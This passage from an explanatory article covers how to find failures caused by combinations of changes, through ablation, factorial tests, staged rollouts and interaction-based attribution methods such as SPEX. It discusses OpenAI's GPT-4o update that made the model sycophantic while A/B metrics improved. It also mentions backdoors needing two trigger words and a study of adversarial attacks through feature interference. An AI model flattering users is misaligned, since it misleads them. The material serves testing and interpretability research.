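The customers who kept service were an unplanned control group. They may have differed in other ways from those who lost it, but Cloudflare also identified the faulty line of code and explained why it ran only under these conditions. The evidence for a joint failure is therefore much stronger than in the GPT-4o case. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

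### Adding changes and removing them

An engineer can investigate several changes by adding each one to the old version or by removing each one from the new version. The two methods use about the same number of tests but find different causes. In the table, the new version contains all four changes, A, B, C and D.

| What causes the failure | Adding one change to the old version | Removing one change from the new version |
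|---|---|---|
| A alone | finds A | finds A |
| A and B together | finds nothing | finds A and B |
| A alone, or B alone | finds A and B | finds nothing |
| A with B, or C with D | finds nothing | finds nothing |

When A and B cause a failure only together, removing either one cures it, so ablation is the better method for a simple joint failure. It can fail when the system contains more than one sufficient cause. If A with B or C with D is enough, removing any one of the four changes leaves the other pair intact. The failure persists, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that none of the four matters. Removing a single change cures the failure only if that change belongs to every minimal cut set present in the system.

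If a system message contains two instructions to be brief, removing either one leaves the other in place, so ablating them one at a time could make both look harmless. Claude Code's system message may have had this kind of duplication. InfoQ reports a user's unconfirmed claim that other instructions to be concise stayed in it after Anthropic withdrew the length limits.

An engineer can avoid this blind spot by leaving each change out if the failure persists without it. Starting with A, B, C and D, the engineer removes A and then B, and leaves both out because the failure persists each time. Removing C now stops the failure, so the engineer puts it back, and the same happens with D. After these four removals, the engineer knows that C and D together are enough to cause the failure. Once C and D are repaired, restoring A and B brings the failure back, which shows that they are a second harmful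 pair.

This procedure assumes that removing a change never causes or exposes a failure. That was not true of the display change in Claude Code, which had been hiding the bug, so removing it would have made the product worse in many sessions.

Measuring the size of each change's effect helps find the causes of additive failures. Suppose the flattery example had a third change that also added 0.6 points. The flattering answer would then be 0.8 ahead, and removing any one of the three changes would still leave it 0.2 ahead. A tester who recorded only whether the model flattered people would see no improvement from any removal, while one who recorded the scores would see that each change contributed 0.6 points.

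### The cost of testing training changes together

A factorial experiment on the GPT-4o update would test every combination of changes, including those that single additions and removals miss. Each combination needs its own trained model, so three changes, to feedback, memory and data, would need eight models, and ten changes would need 1,024. For ten changes, testing only the old and new versions and every single addition and removal would need 22 models, and the covering array described earlier would need 13.

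Training also varies by chance, so two runs with the same recipe can produce slightly different models. An engineer would have to repeat the runs to separate the effect of a change from ordinary variation. Running each of the eight combinations three times would take 24 runs. These would need less compute than 24 full training runs, because the changes affect only the later stages of training and every run can start from the same base model. Using smaller models would reduce the compute further, but a combination that is harmless in a small model might still cause failures in a large one.

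OpenAI may already have had some of the necessary models. If its engineers had scored all their candidate versions for sycophancy, they could have compared the recipes of the more flattering versions with those of the less flattering ones, without training anything new. This comparison would be less clear than a planned experiment, since two recipes might differ in several ways, but scoring a model usually takes much less compute than training it.

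Changes to settings or system messages are much easier to test in combination, because they need no training. A company could give one change to a random half of its users and, independently, a second change to a random half. About a quarter of users would then have neither change, a quarter only the first, a quarter only the second and a quarter both. If Anthropic had tested Claude Code's length instruction this way alongside another change to the system message, it would have had the two missing results. Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system message and to keep testing the effect of each line.

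### Releasing a change in stages

When a company can't test every combination, it can limit the damage from the ones it misses. In a staged rollout, it releases a change to a small group, watches for trouble and then expands the group. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how the company releases new software to employees first, then to a growing share of customers, starting with those who don't pay. If a measurement looks wrong at any stage, the system can restore the old version automatically. The method tests the complete product under real conditions, including ones nobody thought to list.

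Cloudflare had not applied this method to settings and data files, which reached most of its servers within seconds. That speed helped it respond to new attacks, but also let both outages spread across the network. Each outage began with a gradual change, which gave little protection because its consequences spread by a faster route. In November, Cloudflare introduced the database permissions gradually, but every file the query produced went everywhere at once. In December, it was increasing the inspection limit in stages when it turned off the testing tool everywhere.

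Cloudflare also identified two ways better error handling could have contained the November failure. The software that read the bad file could have used safe default values. If the bot detector had crashed anyway, the rest of the system could have let requests through without its score. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company had added gradual releases for settings and a rule that servers should keep the last working file when they can't read a new one. Cloudflare expects that the same mistake would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. The company is assessing its own safeguards, but its prediction follows fairly directly from how they work.

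A staged rollout also needs a measurement that gets worse when the product does. Error pages are easy to count, but flattery made OpenAI's measurements look better, so the company took the result of its A/B test, in effect a first stage, as a reason to continue. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, consider a trial phase for volunteers, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

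The early stages of a rollout may also be too small to include a rare combination, or too short for its effects to appear. The bug in Claude Code appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and users then needed time to notice that the model was forgetting things. Anthropic now plans to use gradual rollouts and waiting periods for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence. It also wants more of its staff to use the public version of Claude Code, because some internal tests had run on a different version.

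When a company runs several staged rollouts at once, a failure can be harder to trace because different users have different combinations of changes. If the company records which changes each user had, it can group users by combination and look for the combination that fails. Without those records, it sees only scattered complaints, like the ones Anthropic first took for normal variation.

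## Tracing which features a trained model combines

Engineers remove changes from a faulty update to find which ones cause the failure. Researchers study a model's answer to a single input in much the same way, by hiding parts of the input, such as words or patches of a picture, and recording how the output changes. This approach, called feature attribution, scores each part by its contribution to the output. Most methods score the parts one at a time, but some also score pairs and larger sets.

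### Shapley values and interactions

SHAP, a popular attribution method, uses an idea that Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the features to an empty input one at a time, in every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added. With two features, A comes first in half the orders and second in the other half, so

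value of A = ½ × [f(A) − f(neither)] + ½ × [f(both) − f(B)]

where f is the output with those features present.

*Feature Interaction* divides a prediction from two features into a constant, an effect for each feature, and an interaction. The Shapley interaction index measures the interaction. For two features, it equals f(both) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither), the contrast used earlier for fog and blur.

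The table applies both formulas to four simple rules.

| Rule | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Value of A | Value of B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a point for each | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AND: both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| OR: either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Exclusive-or: exactly one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

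Under AND, feature A changes nothing if it comes first and raises the output by 1 if it comes second, for an average of 0.5. Under exclusive-or, it raises the output by 1 if it comes first and lowers it by 1 if it comes second, for an average of 0.

The first three rules give identical single-feature scores, although A alone is harmless under AND and sufficient under OR. Only the interaction index distinguishes them. Under exclusive-or, both features score 0 even though together they determine the output. Testing one feature at a time would reveal an effect under exclusive-or, where either feature alone changes the output, but not under AND.

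*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately gave both "never" and "fails" positive scores. But hiding "never" changed the classification to negative, because the positive result depended on the two words together.

### Do a few features decide most predictions?

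Calculating these scores exactly requires running the model once for every combination of present and hidden features, or about a million times for 20 features. Faster methods rely on the assumption that only a few combinations matter.

Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024), inspired by the interaction rule for software, tested whether a small set of features is enough to determine a model's prediction. They used three public datasets, on incomes, mushrooms and breast cancer, and tested logistic regression, support vector machines and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. For each prediction, they scored the features with SHAP and then looked for a small sufficient set with a greedy search, which takes the best available step each time. Most predictions depended on only a subset of the features.

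This is weak evidence for an interaction rule in machine learning. Logistic regression adds up weighted features before converting the total to a probability, so a few features can decide a prediction without interacting in that total. SHAP can give a score of 0 to features that matter only through an exclusive-or, which could mislead a search based on its scores. The number of features that decide an ordinary prediction may also differ from the number needed to cause a failure.

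Two studies examined interactions in language models directly. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduced a model's outputs no matter which parts of the input were hidden. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) likewise found that most interactions were negligible in models such as LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B. It also sets out conditions under which theory predicts this pattern. One condition is that the model doesn't rely on interactions among very many features, so the theory can't rule out such interactions.

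### Searching long texts

A text of 1,000 words contains far too many pairs and larger sets to test one by one. To search them, SPEX represents the model's output as a sum of terms, each belonging to a set of words. A term adds a fixed amount if an even number of its words are present and subtracts it if the number is odd. With a equal to −1 when A is present and +1 when A is hidden, and b defined in the same way, two of the earlier rules become:

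- AND = ¼ − ¼a − ¼b + ¼ab
- exclusive-or = ½ − ½ab

A text of n words has 2^n possible terms. SPEX assumes that few of them are large and that the large ones involve few words, usually no more than five. It then works in four steps:

1. It runs the model on several hundred versions of the text with different words hidden. The choice of versions sorts the terms into groups, and the results give the total for each group. If few terms are large, many groups contain just one large term.
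2. It repeats the runs after switching a chosen set of words, hiding those that were visible and restoring those that were hidden. A term changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of its words.
3. It uses the sign changes from many such switches to work out which words belong to the large term. The switches follow an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, so about 55 are enough for a text of 1,000 words.
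4. It subtracts the terms it has found, which may leave a single large term in another group, and repeats the search.

The terms SPEX finds form a simple formula for predicting the model's output. Kang and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 random versions of each input and measured R², the share of the variation in the output that the formula reproduced, where 1 is a perfect score. The table compares SPEX with LIME, which only adds up scores for single features.

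| Task | Length of input | SPEX | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Judging film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about a paragraph | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Interactions clearly improve the predictions, and for the longest reviews the formula needed only about 82 terms on average. But it left 29% of the variation in those reviews unexplained, and that could include a rare failure. The random versions also have about half their words hidden, while a user's request normally has none hidden, so a high score doesn't guarantee accuracy near the original text.

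SPEX can suggest why a model gave a wrong answer. Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track, then asked GPT-4o mini whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that the two occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. They suggest that the model may have learned the original puzzle too closely.

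A small Llama model answered the same puzzle correctly 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the puzzle's last sentence, a warning that pulling the lever might cause physical strain. These scores were surprising because the warning is another reason not to pull. But removing the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, which supports SPEX's scores.

### Fewer runs and a stronger assumption

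SPEX used up to 43,008 model runs for an input of 1,000 words. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this about tenfold by assuming that an important large set of features usually contains important smaller ones. When they checked this in two tasks, more than 80% of the sets made by dropping one feature from an important set were also important.

ProxySPEX hides random features, runs the model and trains a series of decision trees on the results, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It then extracts the terms from the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough in two of the tasks. On average, the resulting formula reproduced the model's outputs 15% to 25% better than single-feature scores did. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) presents a successor that calculates interaction scores directly from the trees,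 without first discarding small terms.

The assumption holds for AND, whose formula has a term for each feature and one for the pair, but not for exclusive-or, which has only the pair term. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness with an artificial function made only of ten random five-feature terms, on which the trees did poorly.

Even an AND combination becomes hard to find as it includes more features. If a failure requires five particular words and each run hides half the words at random, only about one run in 32 will contain all five. If the failure requires ten words, only about one run in 1,024 will contain them all.

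Modelling interactions does not always justify the extra computation. Butler and colleagues also treated attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words, as features. When they used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to remove, the model stayed more accurate on history questions than when they used single-head scores. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ProxySPEX with a single-head method at finding five heads that matter for mathematics. The single-head method searched 1,024 heads in 300 evaluations and did about as well as ProxySPEX, which searched 96 heads in 500. However, Butler and colleagues had used ten times as many evaluations with ProxySPEX.

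### Stored features that interfere

Attribution can identify which inputs a model combines, but it doesn't explain why an unusual combination would mislead it. One hypothesis is that the cause lies in how networks store features. A feature here is a property that the network detects, such as a loop in the upper half of a handwritten digit. The network represents each feature as a direction in the space of numbers that a layer computes.

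A layer with two numbers has two dimensions, so it can hold two directions at right angles, which don't affect each other. Any third direction must overlap with at least one of them. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic showed that small networks still store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Superposition works well when few features are active at once.

Suppose the directions for features A and B lie 60 degrees on either side of the direction for feature C. A and B each produce a signal of cos 60° = 0.5 along C. If the next layer treats any signal above 0.8 as C, neither feature causes an error alone, but together they produce a signal of 1.0 and the network detects C when it is absent. This is an additive failure, like the overloaded circuit.

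Wilkinson and Anley suggest that training corrects such errors only for combinations of features that occur in the training data, because other combinations don't add to the training error. Their paper, *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, is an undated draft from the security company NCC Group.

Wilkinson and Anley tested the idea on a small network that reads handwritten digits. One branch classified each digit from up to 128 features. The other compressed those features into two dimensions and reconstructed them before classifying the digit. On ordinary digits, the compression lowered accuracy only from 95.8% to 94.3%. In the two-dimensional space, however, the directions for 5 lay between those for 3 and those for 0. When they combined patterns typical of a 3 and a 0 in one picture, the branch with compression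 classified it as a 5, while the other branch gave 3 the highest score. A black-and-white picture they drew by hand gave the same result.

The branch without the squeezing is a useful control because it used the same features and did not make the same mistake. But a picture that mixes a 3 and a 0 has no clear right answer, and Wilkinson and Anley forced nearly 40 features into two dimensions. Larger networks have thousands of dimensions, which gives them much more room to keep features apart.

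They also studied a larger network, using 65,000 feature directions that other researchers had extracted from one of Google's Gemma 2 language models. They measured overlap by cosine similarity, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. On average, a feature's closest neighbour had a similarity of 0.49 to it, and its 27th closest had a similarity of 0.25. They calculated that any four of those 27 neighbours could together produce as much signal as the feature itself, since 4 × 0.25 = 1.

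Wilkinson and Anley did not cause a failure in Gemma. They acknowledge that some close neighbours may be related in meaning, such as two features for similar topics, and that their overlap could then be useful. They also don't know whether an attacker could activate all four features at the same point in the model, which an attack would require. The study therefore demonstrates interference in a tiny network and gives a reason to look for it in large ones.

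Researchers usually extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a layer's activity by adding up feature directions. *PolySAE* (2026) presents a version that also includes interactions between features, trained on four language models of up to about two billion parameters. This version could help researchers study combinations inside a model, but describing an interaction does not show that it causes errors.

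### Combinations that attribution can miss

Exclusive-or is the smallest case of a parity, a rule that depends on whether the number of features present is odd or even. The classifier described earlier, which accepted anyone with an even number of "yes" attributes, was a parity of three features. If each of the k features in a parity is independently present half the time, knowing any k − 1 of them gives no information about the output, because the last one is equally likely to make the total odd or even. No statistic based on fewer than k features can therefore detect the rule, and testing every set of five among 100 features would mean testing about 75 million sets.

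Shapley scores can make a parity rule look additive. Suppose a rule gives 1 when an odd number of three features are present and 0 otherwise. Each feature then has a Shapley value of 1/3. The interaction between A and B is −2 when C is absent and +2 when C is present, so the pair's Shapley interaction index, which averages the two, is 0. A rule that adds a third of a point for each feature gives the same scores for every feature and every pair. Only the interaction index for all three features distinguishes the two rules.

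Large parities may be uncommon in practice. Butler and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that transformers, the networks behind most language models, tend to learn functions that depend on small sets of features. A parity does not show up in averages over many inputs, but it is easy to detect by changing one of its features and keeping the others fixed, because any such change reverses the output.

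In practice, attribution also explains only the inputs someone supplies. If a prompt contains only one of the two trigger words a backdoor needs, the model behaves normally whichever words the program hides, so hiding words can't reveal the effect of the missing one. Similarly, hiding patches of a clear photograph would not have produced the blur and scanner errors that changed Qwen2.5-VL's answer from "black" to "brown". A tester must first find a failing input, through covering arrays, monitoring or users' complaints, before attribution can help narrow down the cause. Slice discovery also starts from failures, but looks for what many failing inputs have in common.

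### Predicted interactions that don't exist

Testers can't run every combination, so they may use a second model to predict the ones they skip. Gijsen, Seiler and Ritter (2026), in *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions*, show that such predictions can include interactions that don't exist. They studied flow models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic data. In one experiment, the models predicted the signal a wearable pulse sensor would record through skin with different amounts of pigment and blood. The researchers used a simulator to produce the signals, so they knew the true interaction between pigment and blood and could reduce it to zero without changing the separate effects.

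The researchers trained the models on most combinations and tested them on the rest, which lay in one corner of the range. Even when the researchers set the true interaction to zero, the models predicted an interaction. This false interaction was about 19% as large as the removed one in the corner with little pigment and little blood, and about 8% as large in the opposite corner.

The models could be accurate overall while getting the interaction wrong, because the separate effects were much larger. When the researchers restored the interaction and withheld three-quarters of the combinations, starting from the low corner, the overall error was about 17% of the size of the response, but the error in the interaction was 99%, no better than predicting no interaction.

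As with Yates's measurements, an interaction also includes the errors of all four predictions, so if each is wrong by 0.1, the interaction can be wrong by 0.4. The error also depends on how researchers summarise the output. In the high corner, the models recovered nearly all of the interaction in the raw signal. After the researchers converted the signal to a standard measure of pulse strength, only half of the true interaction remained, along with a false pattern almost twice its size.

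More relevant training data helped in some cases. Gijsen and colleagues also predicted how cells respond when scientists activate two genes at once. The models recovered 66% of the interaction when the training data included other pairs with the same genes, but only 41% when it didn't. A model trained without any joint examples has to rely on its built-in assumptions.

These experiments tested flow models, not the formulas from SPEX or the decision trees in TestifAI, which may make different errors. But those methods also predict results for combinations nobody has run, and their developers mostly judge them by overall accuracy. A tester can check a predicted interaction between two features by running the combination and its three matched controls.
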